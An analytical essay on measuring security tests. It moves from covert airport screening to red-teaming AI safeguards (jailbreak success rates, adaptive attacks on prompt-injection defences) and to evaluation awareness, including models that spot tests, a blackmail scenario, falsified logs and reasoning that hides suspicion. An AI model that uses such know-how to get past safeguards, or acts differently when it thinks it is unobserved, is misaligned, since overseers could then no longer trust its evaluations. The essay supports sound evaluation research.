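To measure whether its staff have improved, an agency has to keep its tests equally hard. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,184 covert tests of X-ray screening at a European airport. Screeners found 79% of the items. The airport's quality control team had rated the difficulty of most tests on a three-level scale. Compared with the first level, the odds of detection were 0.34 times as high at the second and 0.12 times as high at the third.

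For a gun at the main checkpoint and a screener of average skill, those ratios correspond to detection rates of about 82%, 61% and 35%. An airport that ran 70% of its tests at the first level, 20% at the second and 10% at the third would report a detection rate of 73%. If it changed the mix to 10%, 20% and 70% the next year, the rate would drop to 45% with no change in the screeners.

The quality control team made its final ratings by looking at the X-ray image after the test, when the result was known. A rater who knows that a screener missed the item may be more likely to rate the item as hard, which would exaggerate the differences between the difficulty levels. To avoid this, someone who doesn't know the result should do the rating.

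Standard equipment also makes tests easier to compare. Inspection's headquarters specialists build all of its threat items, and FPS has used a standard test kit in all its regions since 2022. Comparisons with earlier FPS tests are doubtful. GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025) notes that guards found the item in 18 of 53 FPS tests that GAO reported in 2010 (34%), and in about half of 488 tests from 2020 to 2023. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap that wide. But the records are too unreliable to show which items the later testers carried, so the guards may have improved or the items may have become easier to find.

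Staff learn to recognize test items that never change, and attackers move on to new ones. An agency could address both problems by repeating a fixed set of tests every year to measure change and using the rest to look for new weaknesses. It would have to report the two sets separately, and each would have a smaller sample.

### Recording the result

Someone has to decide what counts as a detection, preferably before the test. At one VA hospital, an investigator carried a knife through a metal detector and set off the alarm, but nobody questioned or searched him. GAO counted this as a miss. A manager who was judged on the hospital's score might have been tempted to count the alarm as a detection.

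FPS's records show that test results can be unreliable even without a motive to cheat. GAO found that testers had recorded similar outcomes of similar tests as a pass in some cases and a fail in others. It had to drop 41 of the 529 records, some because the description didn't support the stated result or didn't describe a covert test. The dropped records could change the detection rate only slightly. If guards detected 244 items in the other 488 tests, or 50%, adding 41 detections would raise the rate to 54% and adding 41 misses would lower it to 46%. The inconsistent marking could matter more, because nobody knows how many of the remaining results it affected.

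The testers had also entered "human factor" as the reason for failure in more than 80% of the cases. In several of these, their descriptions suggested a more specific cause, such as faulty equipment or a badly conducted second search.

The people who record results should have no stake in the score. For example, people who don't know which unit they are judging can score the tests from video. Rules for discarding tests also need to be in place beforehand, so that nobody can drop inconvenient results. Inspection writes its exclusion rules before testing begins, and its technical staff check the data as they come in. All of this takes staff time, and screeners might recognise an extra observer at the checkpoint.

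The TSA has also tried to change the incentives. Since fiscal year 2018, its annual evaluations of airport directors have taken into account how closely local test results match those of headquarters tests. A director who lets local scores become inflated will widen the gap and be marked down for it. But a director could also close the gap by warning screeners when the headquarters team arrives.

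### How many tests

Fortune (2015) described the 67 misses in 70 airport tests as a 95% failure rate. With so few tests, the true rate could be several points higher or lower. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values, calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. Inspection requires a confidence interval for every detection rate it reports.

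For a proportion close to 0 or 1, the Wilson interval is a good choice. If p is the observed proportion, n is the number of tests and z is 1.96, its limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 67 misses in 70 tests, the interval runs from about 88% to 99%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives an upper limit above 100%.

Estimates near 50% are less precise. In GAO's own tests of federal buildings, guards found a baton, pepper spray or a knife in 14 of 27 attempts. The Wilson interval for that detection rate is 34% to 69%, so the guards could be missing between about a third and two-thirds of such items.

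If n independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from setting (1 − r)ⁿ, the chance of seeing no failures when the true rate is r, equal to 5% and solving for r. After 300 tests without a failure, a true failure rate of up to about 1% is still plausible. The border programme, at 18 operations a year, would need almost 17 years to run that many.

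The same rule applies when staff detect nothing. VA staff detected none of the knives that GAO's investigators carried into 30 medical facilities, so the true detection rate could still be as high as about 10%. But GAO chose the 30 sites for variety, not at random, so this limit doesn't strictly apply to all of the VA's more than 1,300 facilities. The result is also weak evidence of how alert the staff were, because 28 of the sites had no metal detector and the knife was inside a backpack.

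These formulas assume that the tests are independent, but results from one airport tend to resemble each other. If testers make m attempts at each site and the correlation between results at the same site is ρ, the tests are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose the 70 airport tests took place at 15 airports, the number CBS News gave, and ρ was 0.2. They would be worth about 40 independent tests, and the interval for the failure rate would widen to 84% to 99%. Visiting more airports and making fewer attempts at each would narrow it, at the price of more travel.

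Measuring improvement takes larger samples. An agency needs about 290 tests before a change and 290 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the detection rate from 20% to 30%. Inspection ran 280 tests of a single scenario in fiscal year 2016, so a national programme could run tests on this scale, though a single airport could not.

A confidence interval allows only for chance, and not for tests that staff recognised.

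### Testing with and without a warning

An agency can measure the effect of a warning by running the same test on warned and unwarned shifts. It would assign shifts to the two groups at random and use the same items and testers for both. The warning should tell staff that a test will take place that day but not what the testers will carry.

Suppose staff catch 150 of 200 items on shifts that were warned and 100 of 200 on shifts that weren't. The warning raised detection by 25 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 16 to 34. With the same rates but only 20 tests in each group, the interval would be about −4 to 54, and the agency couldn't be confident that the warning had any effect.

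If staff recognise some of the covert tests, this comparison understates the effect. Rearranging the earlier formula for a partly recognised test gives the gap between the warned and covert scores:

d1 − M = (1 − a)(d1 − d0)

If staff recognised a fifth of the covert tests before deciding what to do (a = 0.2), the 25-point gap is 80% of the full effect, so the full effect is about 31 points. The detection rate in the covert tests was 50%, but the rate for staff who suspect nothing would then be about 44%.

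The agency should also count the harmless bags that staff search on each kind of shift, because warned staff may catch more test items only by searching more bags than they could keep up every day. The warned and unwarned shifts should be well apart, or staff will pass the warning on.

The TSA's parallel local and headquarters tests come close to this design. Screeners passed all the local tests that GAO's auditors watched and failed many of the headquarters tests. But the TSA did not deliberately warn screeners about the local tests, so nobody knows how many were aware of them.

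### Danger, deception and missing evidence

A tester who acts too much like an attacker could get shot or set off an evacuation. Using less dangerous items reduces this risk but limits what a test can measure. GAO's investigators carried bomb components into federal buildings in 2009, but in the recent tests they carried knives, batons and pepper spray. Finding a baton is weak evidence that a guard would recognise bomb components.

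Covert tests also deceive people who never agreed to the particular test. In VA waiting rooms, investigators drank for five minutes from a bottle labelled vodka, in view of patients as well as staff. The TSA never asks passengers to act as testers, which avoids one imposition on them. An employer can tell staff that tests will happen without saying when, and explain each one soon afterwards.

Punishing individuals for a single miss is harder to justify. A screener with the European airport's average detection rate of 79% has about an even chance of failing at least one of three independent tests. Screeners in that study had only about 2.5 covert tests each over four years. Buser and colleagues found that screeners needed an average of 214 projected threats each to reach the reliability that psychologists recommend when a score has consequences for a person. The retraining that US law requires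 after a failed test is defensible as a precaution, but one failure is poor evidence that a screener is worse than other screeners.

Secrecy also makes it impossible for outsiders to check a rate. A published rate might help an attacker choose a target, particularly if it is broken down by item or airport. Still, GAO published results for the building guards, whom DHS also oversees. Even where a rate must stay secret, an agency could publish how it chose the sites, how many tests it ran, how many it discarded, and who knew about the tests beforehand.

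Testers who follow these rules still lack a set of real attacks to compare with their results. Guards at federal buildings found more than 750,000 prohibited items from fiscal year 2020 to 2023, but nobody knows how many they missed. That number can't be estimated from the guards' detection rate of about half in covert tests, because many real visitors carry such items openly or by mistake. For these common items, FPS could estimate the miss rate by searching a random sample of visitors again after the guards let them in.

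Real bombs are too rare to check whether screeners who do well in tests also find more of them, so the closest available check is whether different kinds of staged test agree. Buser and colleagues found that screeners who did better on projected threats also did better in covert tests, with the odds of detection rising by almost half for each standard deviation in the projection score. This is good evidence that the two tests measure a common skill. But they would agree just as well if real bombs were harder to find than the fakes used in either test.

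## Red-teaming AI safeguards

A chatbot on the market usually has several safeguards. Its developers train the model to refuse harmful requests. Filters, often smaller AI models called classifiers, check what the user sends and what the model writes, and block anything they classify as harmful. The company can also monitor accounts for repeated suspicious requests, have staff read flagged conversations, and ban users. A red team may test all of these safeguards or only some, and its results depend heavily on which ones it tests.

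### What each layer stops

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measured how many jailbreak attempts each layer of safeguards stops. They had invited outsiders to attack a version of Claude protected by filters, and then re-ran a random tenth of the outsiders' prompts with different layers in place. They counted a prompt as successful if the answer was at least half as detailed as one from a model without safeguards.

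| Safeguards in place | Prompts that succeeded | As a share of the unguarded rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 100% |
| Trained refusals | 14% | 88% |
| Trained refusals and input filter | 2% | 13% |
| Trained refusals, input and output filters | 0.5% | 3% |

Only 16% of the prompts worked on a model with no safeguards, probably because the attackers had altered their questions so much to get past the filters. With trained refusals, 14% still worked, so the refusals stopped only about one in eight of the prompts that could do harm. The filters stopped most of the rest.

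In a separate automated test, Anthropic counted only prompts that had worked on an unguarded model. Of these, 86% succeeded against trained refusals alone and 4.4% against refusals and filters together, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's own summary of the research. So trained refusals let through 14% of attacks in the other test and 86% in this one, mainly because the testers counted different prompts. The two tests used different versions of Claude and different questions, but the 86% is close to the 88% in the table.

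A tester whose account is exempt from filtering, or who works with the filters off, tests only the model and not the other layers. With the prompts in the table, that tester would report that 14% succeed, although the full product lets through only 0.5%. Testing without filters is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do. When the UK AI Security Institute measured the hacking ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it warned that the results did not necessarily reflect what ordinary users could get from the model, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute tested the safeguards separately.

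Testing a filter by itself can also mislead. One of Anthropic's outside attackers seemed to have beaten the filters completely because Anthropic had connected them incorrectly. After the output filter flagged an answer, up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) of it still reached the user. A test of the filter alone would have counted that as a detection.

Models whose weights have been published have no outer layers to test. Anyone can run a copy of the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, without the company's filters, and the company has no account to ban. Davies, who leads a red team at the UK AI Security Institute, says in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that such models are about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

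### Fixed lists and adaptive attacks

The number of attempts also affects the score. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k attempts works is

1 − 0.99^k

which is 1% for a single attempt, 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. A tester could call any of these the attack success rate of the same safeguard. If the company bans an account after 20 blocked attempts, the figure for one account is 18%, although an attacker who opens five accounts is back to 63%. A test that exempts the attackers from bans can't measure this protection.

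Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their chance of success should rise with repeated attempts. A fixed list of attacks, written in advance and often against a different model, leaves this out. The developers of a new safeguard may also have trained it on similar examples.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which they designed or revised to get past each defence. The defences were meant to stop either jailbreaks or prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

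On a standard benchmark, the attack success rate against one defence rose from 2% with the benchmark's fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive attacks. The most resistant of the four filters in the study still let through 71% of attacks.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition in which more than 500 people broke every defence they faced. On a subset of the tests, at least one person succeeded every time, while an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time. Hundreds of people had many more chances than one program to find an attack that worked, so this doesn't show that a typical person is the better attacker. But a developer who has tried only automated attacks has probably missed some weaknesses.

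The study is strong evidence that a good score on a fixed list is a poor guide to how well a defence resists a determined attacker, but weaker evidence about the danger from ordinary attackers. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence and assumed plenty of computing power. When they attacked filters, their program had access to the filter's confidence score, which a company can hide from its users. They tested whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break, so a defence that lasted a day could score the same as one that lasted a minute. They accept that filters are still useful against unsophisticated attacks.

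Against one defence, an automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of how the defence worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge, so inside knowledge accounted for only 19 percentage points. John Pistole's complaint that airport testers knew too much would apply only to that difference.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues tested filters called Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, has a language model generate examples of both, and trains the filters on those examples. The filters are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on nearly all harmful questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

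Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype over two months, and 183 of them actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the prototype to answer ten set questions, each at least half as fully as an unguarded model would. None of the 113 reports contained such a jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, though they warn that participants may have overstated their hours.

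Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had asked only for universal jailbreaks, since a partial one would also reveal a worrying gap. Nine reports did contain answers to more than six of the ten questions, judged by the half-detail standard. Sharma and colleagues argue, in effect, that making such a weapon takes many steps and an amateur would need reliable help with nearly all of them. Their best attacker got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an amateur had a 60% chance of getting a full answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.6%.

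That calculation assumes the steps are independent and equally hard, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. It also assumes the attacker has no other source of help. An attacker who already knew seven of the steps would need only the other three, and could get all three about 22% of the time. Willison's objection is therefore a good one for attackers with some training, though Anthropic's rule suits the complete novices it was meant for.

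Another problem with the scoring was that the most successful participants mostly exploited weaknesses in the automated marking. Sharma and colleagues believe that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores implied. If so, the prototype was stronger than its results suggest.

The prototype was also unusable, since it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website. An improved version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals, which was not statistically significant. But the 183 people had not attacked that version, and the paper's evidence for its strength came from automated tests. The abstract mentions both the thousands of hours of red-teaming and the 0.38% figure, so a hurried reader could easily think that one system achieved both.

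In February 2025, Anthropic let the public spend a week trying to get a guarded version of Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The safeguards held for five days. In the last two days, four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total.

This is less of a reversal than it seems. By the rule of three, a test with no successes in 4,720 hours is still compatible with one success in every 1,600 hours or so, though the rule is only a rough guide here because an attacker's hours aren't independent of one another. The conditions had also changed. Public entrants could use an automated grader to check whether an answer was good enough, while most of the invited attackers got feedback once and could retry once. Anthropic also added prizes of $10,000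 and $20,000 on the third day, so money may have helped as well as time.

Anthropic argues that both tests gave attackers more help than they would have in real life. A real attacker could find out whether an answer was right only by following it, which is slow and difficult. Anthropic would also be monitoring accounts and could update its filters, which it left unchanged during the challenge. These are fair points, and they mean the challenge measured the refusals and filters but not the account monitoring. But a real attacker isn't limited to a week and has no reason to report a jailbreak that works.

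*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's replacement for these filters. People first attacked a version of the old filters again and, in 695,000 queries, found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions. Four of these got it to answer all eight. Attackers then made 198,000 queries against the replacement over about 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

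Testers found one vulnerability per 198,000 queries in the replacement, compared with one per 53,000 in the old filters. The replacement is probably better, but the evidence is weaker than it may seem from the number of queries, because testers found only 14 vulnerabilities in total. If the two systems were equally easy to break, there would still be about a 15% chance of finding at most one of the 14 in the replacement.

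Results also depend on who is attacking. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme made 569,000 queries to an intermediate version without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the programme found some, but needed substantial effort and automated tools. The final version may have no known universal jailbreak only because nobody with those skills has spent long enough on it.

The replacement refused 0.05% of a month's traffic. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls this an 87% drop from the original system, whose rate it takes as the 0.38% found in the sample of 5,000 conversations. In their own side-by-side comparison, Cunningham and colleagues put the old filters at 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. Both systems refuse far less than the prototype, which was unusable at 44%, so refusals are no longer much of an objection.

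### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. Because the pass rate would be zero for every system, the institute also records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak.

The UK AI Security Institute reports that the time needed to jailbreak a model for biological misuse increased 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Davies gives times of about 10 minutes and 7 hours for models six months apart, which is consistent with that increase. But a model that resists one kind of misuse may not resist others. Davies also cites about five hours for biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. He attributes the gains to engineering effort on safeguards, since more capable models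 are hardly any harder to jailbreak.

The latest published figure appears to be for OpenAI. In 2026 the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, apparently in the same test. The earlier seven-hour result came from a biology test, so the difference doesn't show that safeguards have got worse.

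The time experts need to break a safeguard is more informative than a pass rate that is always zero, but it is easy to over-interpret. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the rise from minutes to hours as a roughly 40-fold improvement, but successful attacks may not fall by the same factor. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, 900 of them would keep trying for at least ten minutes, and 50 would keep trying for at least seven hours. If all were as skilled as the institute's experts, raising the time needed from ten minutes to seven hours would reduce successes from 900 to 50, which is 18-fold. If one of the 50 then posted the jailbreak online, the others could use it in minutes until the company blocked it.

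The time needed to break a safeguard also depends on the testers' experience and tools. Experts who have broken one model may break the next one faster because of what they learnt, which would hide an improvement in the safeguards. Automation could make older figures obsolete, because the hours an expert needs without an automated tool don't indicate how much protection a safeguard gives once such a tool exists. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

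Expert hours also aren't comparable with the totals from Anthropic's tests. The institute's seven hours is the time its experts took to succeed, while the 3,700 hours in the public challenge are the combined time of 339 people, about 11 hours each, most of whom failed. The nearest equivalent for Anthropic's filters is the average of 27 hours that participants reported spending on each of the four jailbreaks that answered all eight questions.

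An hours figure alone can't establish whether a product is safe enough to release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, published in February 2025, sets out five principles as a step-by-step plan for evaluating safeguards. Three months later, the institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* added an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Such an argument has to state how many people are likely to attack, how long they would persist, and how quickly the company would notice. Red-teaming alone can't supply these quantities, which were invented in the example of the 1,000 attackers.

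### Undercover tests of live chatbots

The companies helped shape most of these tests. OpenAI supplied the hacking queries for GPT-5.5, and Anthropic wrote the questions and grading rules for tests of its own filters. Outsiders can also run covert tests by signing up as ordinary users without telling the company.

For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds. They recorded conversations of up to two hours about self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse, using 20 prepared prompts for each child. ChatGPT's rules require users to be at least 13 and to have parental consent if they are under 18, but the researchers found that the service neither checked ages nor recorded consent.

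One of the invented children received dangerous advice about self-harm within two minutes, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025). Another asked about getting drunk and later received a party plan that included illegal drugs. ChatGPT appeared to ignore his date of birth and obvious signs of his age in his messages, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. When ChatGPT refused a prompt, simply rewording it was enough to get an answer, according to Altiorem's research summary, *Fake friend*.

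The best-known result is that 53% of ChatGPT's responses (638 of 1,200) were harmful (Education Week, 2025). Education Week also reports that 47% of the harmful responses came with a follow-up that encouraged more harmful behaviour. The count of 1,200 appears to come from a separate step in which the researchers sent the 60 prompts again, since it equals 20 responses per prompt.

Responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, as repeated tests at one airport do. If their correlation is 0.5, the 1,200 responses carry about as much information as 114 independent ones, and the margin of error around the 53% figure is about 9 percentage points either way. If the researchers sent the prompts through an interface for software developers, as people usually do for bulk runs, the figure also doesn't reflect anything the ChatGPT app does with a user's age. In that case, the recorded conversations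 are better evidence of what a child would see, although there were only three.

Even three conversations can show things that invited red-teaming usually doesn't. The test covered the whole product, starting with the sign-up page, and exposed a missing age check that nobody would find by attacking a filter. OpenAI had no chance to prepare. The prompts were also much closer to what a curious or unhappy teenager might type than to what an expert might produce in seven hours. A model whose safeguards on biological weapons take an expert hours to defeat may still give a child bad advice about alcohol straight away, because the company has put its effort elsewhere.

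The researchers chose subjects where they expected problems, so the 53% doesn't estimate how often teenagers get harmful answers in ordinary use, where a typical conversation might be about homework. Estimating that rate would require knowing how often 13-year-olds ask about these subjects and how they word their questions. Even a low rate could affect many children, since Altiorem cites surveys in which 72% of US teenagers had used an AI companion and 52% used one regularly.

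The accounts were also new. A teenager who has talked to a chatbot for months may get different answers, because earlier conversations can influence later ones, and the company has had longer to notice warning signs and act on them. A two-hour conversation gives account monitoring and human review little time to work, so a failure is mainly a failure of the refusals and filters.

Marking is also difficult because people can disagree about whether a response is harmful, for instance when it gives a child the facts they asked for along with a warning and a helpline number. The Center for Countering Digital Hate campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies, so independent markers would make its count more convincing. Independent marking matters less for the worst examples, which readers can judge for themselves.

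A list of risky prompts also can't measure false alarms, such as a refusal to discuss alcohol, food or sadness with a teenager seeking help. A fairer test would include harmless questions on the same subjects and count how many the chatbot refused to answer.

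## How AI models recognise tests

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling about 482,000 diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. The software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched the official laboratory procedure, it ran the emissions controls in full. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level.

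Volkswagen's engineers knew the test procedure and wrote a rule to detect it. A language model has no such hand-written rule, but it can use what it learned from text and training tasks to infer from its input that a situation is staged. This inference is much less reliable than Volkswagen's rule. The car software recognised nearly every test, so a is close to 1 in the formula for a partly recognised test, and it seldom mistook a real journey for a test, so b is close to 0. A language model misses some tests and mistakes some real situations for tests, and how often it makes these errors varies from one test to the next.

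### Signs of a staged situation

Contrived stakes are one sign that a scenario is a test. In one Anthropic test, a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Few real inboxes contain both a motive for blackmail and the means to carry it out. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model voiced clear suspicion mainly in scenarios that were extreme or hinted at testing. In one extreme scenario, the model was told that a hostile AI had stolen it. In one that hinted at testing, it was told that someone was checking whether it underperformed on purpose.

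Synthetic data can also reveal a test. Invented web pages and company records tend to be tidier than real ones, and they may contain placeholder names or lack the irrelevant material found in real file systems. Agentic tasks, where models use tools such as a browser or a command line, contain more clues because folder names and system settings can also look artificial.

Tool responses may also contradict each other, because they are often made up by a program or a second AI model. If a simulated inbox shows three messages and is empty a moment later, the model being tested has good evidence that the inbox is not real.

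Finally, a model may recognise the specific test it is given. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model identified a published benchmark of hard web searches and decrypted the answers.

Some of these cues are easy to remove. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum overview of the research, adding typos and a phrase such as "my teacher sent me this" to a prompt drastically reduced models' suspicion that they were being tested. Making a simulated company consistent is much harder, which is one reason developers have started to build tests from real conversations.

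### Sorting transcripts

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, a 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues, is the usual starting point for measuring how well models recognise tests. The team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, split evenly between tests and real use and between chats and agentic tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. They asked nine models whether each transcript came from a test, wording the question five ways, and had two people do the same task for comparison.

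Each score below is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" rating than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1.

| Transcripts | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Agentic tasks | 0.95 | 0.996 |
| All | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Under the same assumptions as for baggage screeners, a score of 0.95 corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.3. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was therefore slightly better at telling agentic tests from real tasks than the hypothetical screener with a d′ of 2 was at telling threats from harmless bags.

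Models could often identify the purpose of a test as well. When the prompt stated that a transcript came from an evaluation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the evaluation's purpose 93% of the time. When asked an open-ended question without that hint, it did so nearly half the time. The models' explanations mentioned formatting, synthetic web pages and the hidden "flags" that hackers look for in practice exercises, and those from the strongest models named particular benchmarks.

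A model that can tell test transcripts from real ones when asked may seldom think about tests unprompted. Similarly, a screener who could sort videos of bag searches into real ones and tests might never think about tests during a shift. The question itself raises the possibility of a test, and some models even took it as a sign that they were being tested at that moment. The choice of transcripts also matters, because a model that recognised a public collection of real chats could label them correctly without noticing anything about tests in general.

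The scores also depend only on how a model ranks the transcripts, so they don't reflect where it sets the threshold for calling one a test. The models set this threshold, known in signal detection as the criterion, too low, and so called too many transcripts tests. Newer models were no better in this respect.

### Why models suspect tests

Models learn to recognise tests largely through reinforcement learning, in which a program grades a model's attempts at a task and the developer adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. A model that works out what the grader checks for can score higher, so this training may reward thinking about graders.

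In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed OpenAI's o3 model through part of this training, before it had any safety training. They gave it staged scenarios that test alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The share of runs in which o3 wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included no alignment scenarios. The share stayed at zero on tests of engineering skill.

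They also rule out the possibility that the model mentioned tests more often only because it was writing more. In a scenario about falsifying logs, the model reasoned more about graders and oversight while its reasoning stayed about the same length. In another scenario, where the model was told it was being evaluated, its remarks about the evaluation became more common over training when a high score would block its release, but not when a low score would. This fits the idea that the model learnt to think about tests where it had a reason to underperform, although one model's training history can't show which part of the training was responsible.

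Training on scenarios that closely resemble the tests appears to have a stronger effect. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that voiced suspicion on one set of staged temptations rose from 20% to 80% over the later stages of training Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that Anthropic found this set "very similar to ones we used in training". The model may have learnt to recognise that type of scenario, much as screeners learn to recognise a fake bomb that testers keep reusing.

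Removing training examples that mention tests may not stop a model's suspicion of being tested from rising. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, describes filtering out every such example before a short training run. Suspicion still rose during the run. Hobbhahn concludes that developers should expect this by default when they use reinforcement learning on modern models.

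Text about evaluations is another likely cause. Training data can include research papers on AI tests, published test transcripts and news stories about models that noticed they were being tested. The evidence is mostly indirect. In its reasoning, Meta's Muse Spark named Apollo Research and METR, another testing organisation, and called some scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". OpenAI's o3 used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety research group, for almost anything to do with evaluation. A grading program would be unlikely to teach a model these names, so they probably came from text. But most of a model's suspicion could still have another source. To separate the causes, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with text about evaluations and one without.

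General ability probably also helps models recognise tests. A model that is good at finding contradictions in a contract will also find them in a badly built test, and developers can hardly remove that skill. The forum overview cites research in which signs of evaluation awareness increased steadily with model size.

### Suspicion in writing

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can count how often the reasoning mentions a test. This is the most common measure of evaluation awareness. Its advantage is that anyone can read the passages and check them.

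A model can remark more often that it is being tested without recognising tests more often. Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more such remarks than Claude Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Anthropic attributed the increase mostly to more refusals and a change in how the model worded them, and less to a change in how it reasoned about tests.

A count can also miss suspicion that a model expresses in unexpected words. During training, o3 increasingly used terms such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be checking or grading it, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to spot these terms.

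The most serious weakness of relying on a model's written reasoning is that the model can stop mentioning something that still affects its behaviour. In the scenario about falsifying logs, o3 mentioned graders or oversight in its reasoning in 54.9% of runs late in its capabilities training, and in 2.7% by the time OpenAI released it. Misbehaviour also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped mentioning it.

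Developers can cause the second outcome by accident. If training penalises suspicious-looking reasoning, a model may learn to write more innocent-looking reasoning without changing its behaviour. The forum overview reports that Anthropic mistakenly exposed the written reasoning to this kind of pressure in about 7.8% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Low counts for those two models are therefore weaker evidence.

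### Suspicion inside the model

To find suspicion that a model doesn't write down, researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. Researchers record the activations while the model reads known tests and known real conversations, then find the weights that best separate the two. For activations h₁ to hₙ, the probe's score is

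s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + k

where the w's are the weights and k is a constant. A high score means that the activations look more like those from tests.

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples. If the tests were neatly formatted and the real conversations were full of typos, the probe may detect neatness. Even if a probe does track suspicion, that doesn't show that the suspicion affects the model's behaviour. And because the probe computes a weighted sum, it can miss suspicion that the model encodes in a more complicated way.

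Other methods turn activations into words. NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching* reports that Anthropic found "fake" and "fictional" among the concepts active inside Sonnet 4.5 during the blackmail scenario, and that suppressing such concepts changed its behaviour. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a model to describe the activations in sentences. One description was "this appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation", although Mythos Preview's own reasoning contained no sign of suspicion. These descriptions can include invented content, so researchers need other evidence before relying on any one of them.

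Anthropic's recent measure adds a judgement about whether a model's suspicion of a test influenced a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the method from the system card, the report Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the tools' readouts connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice or action. By this measure, Anthropic flagged 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

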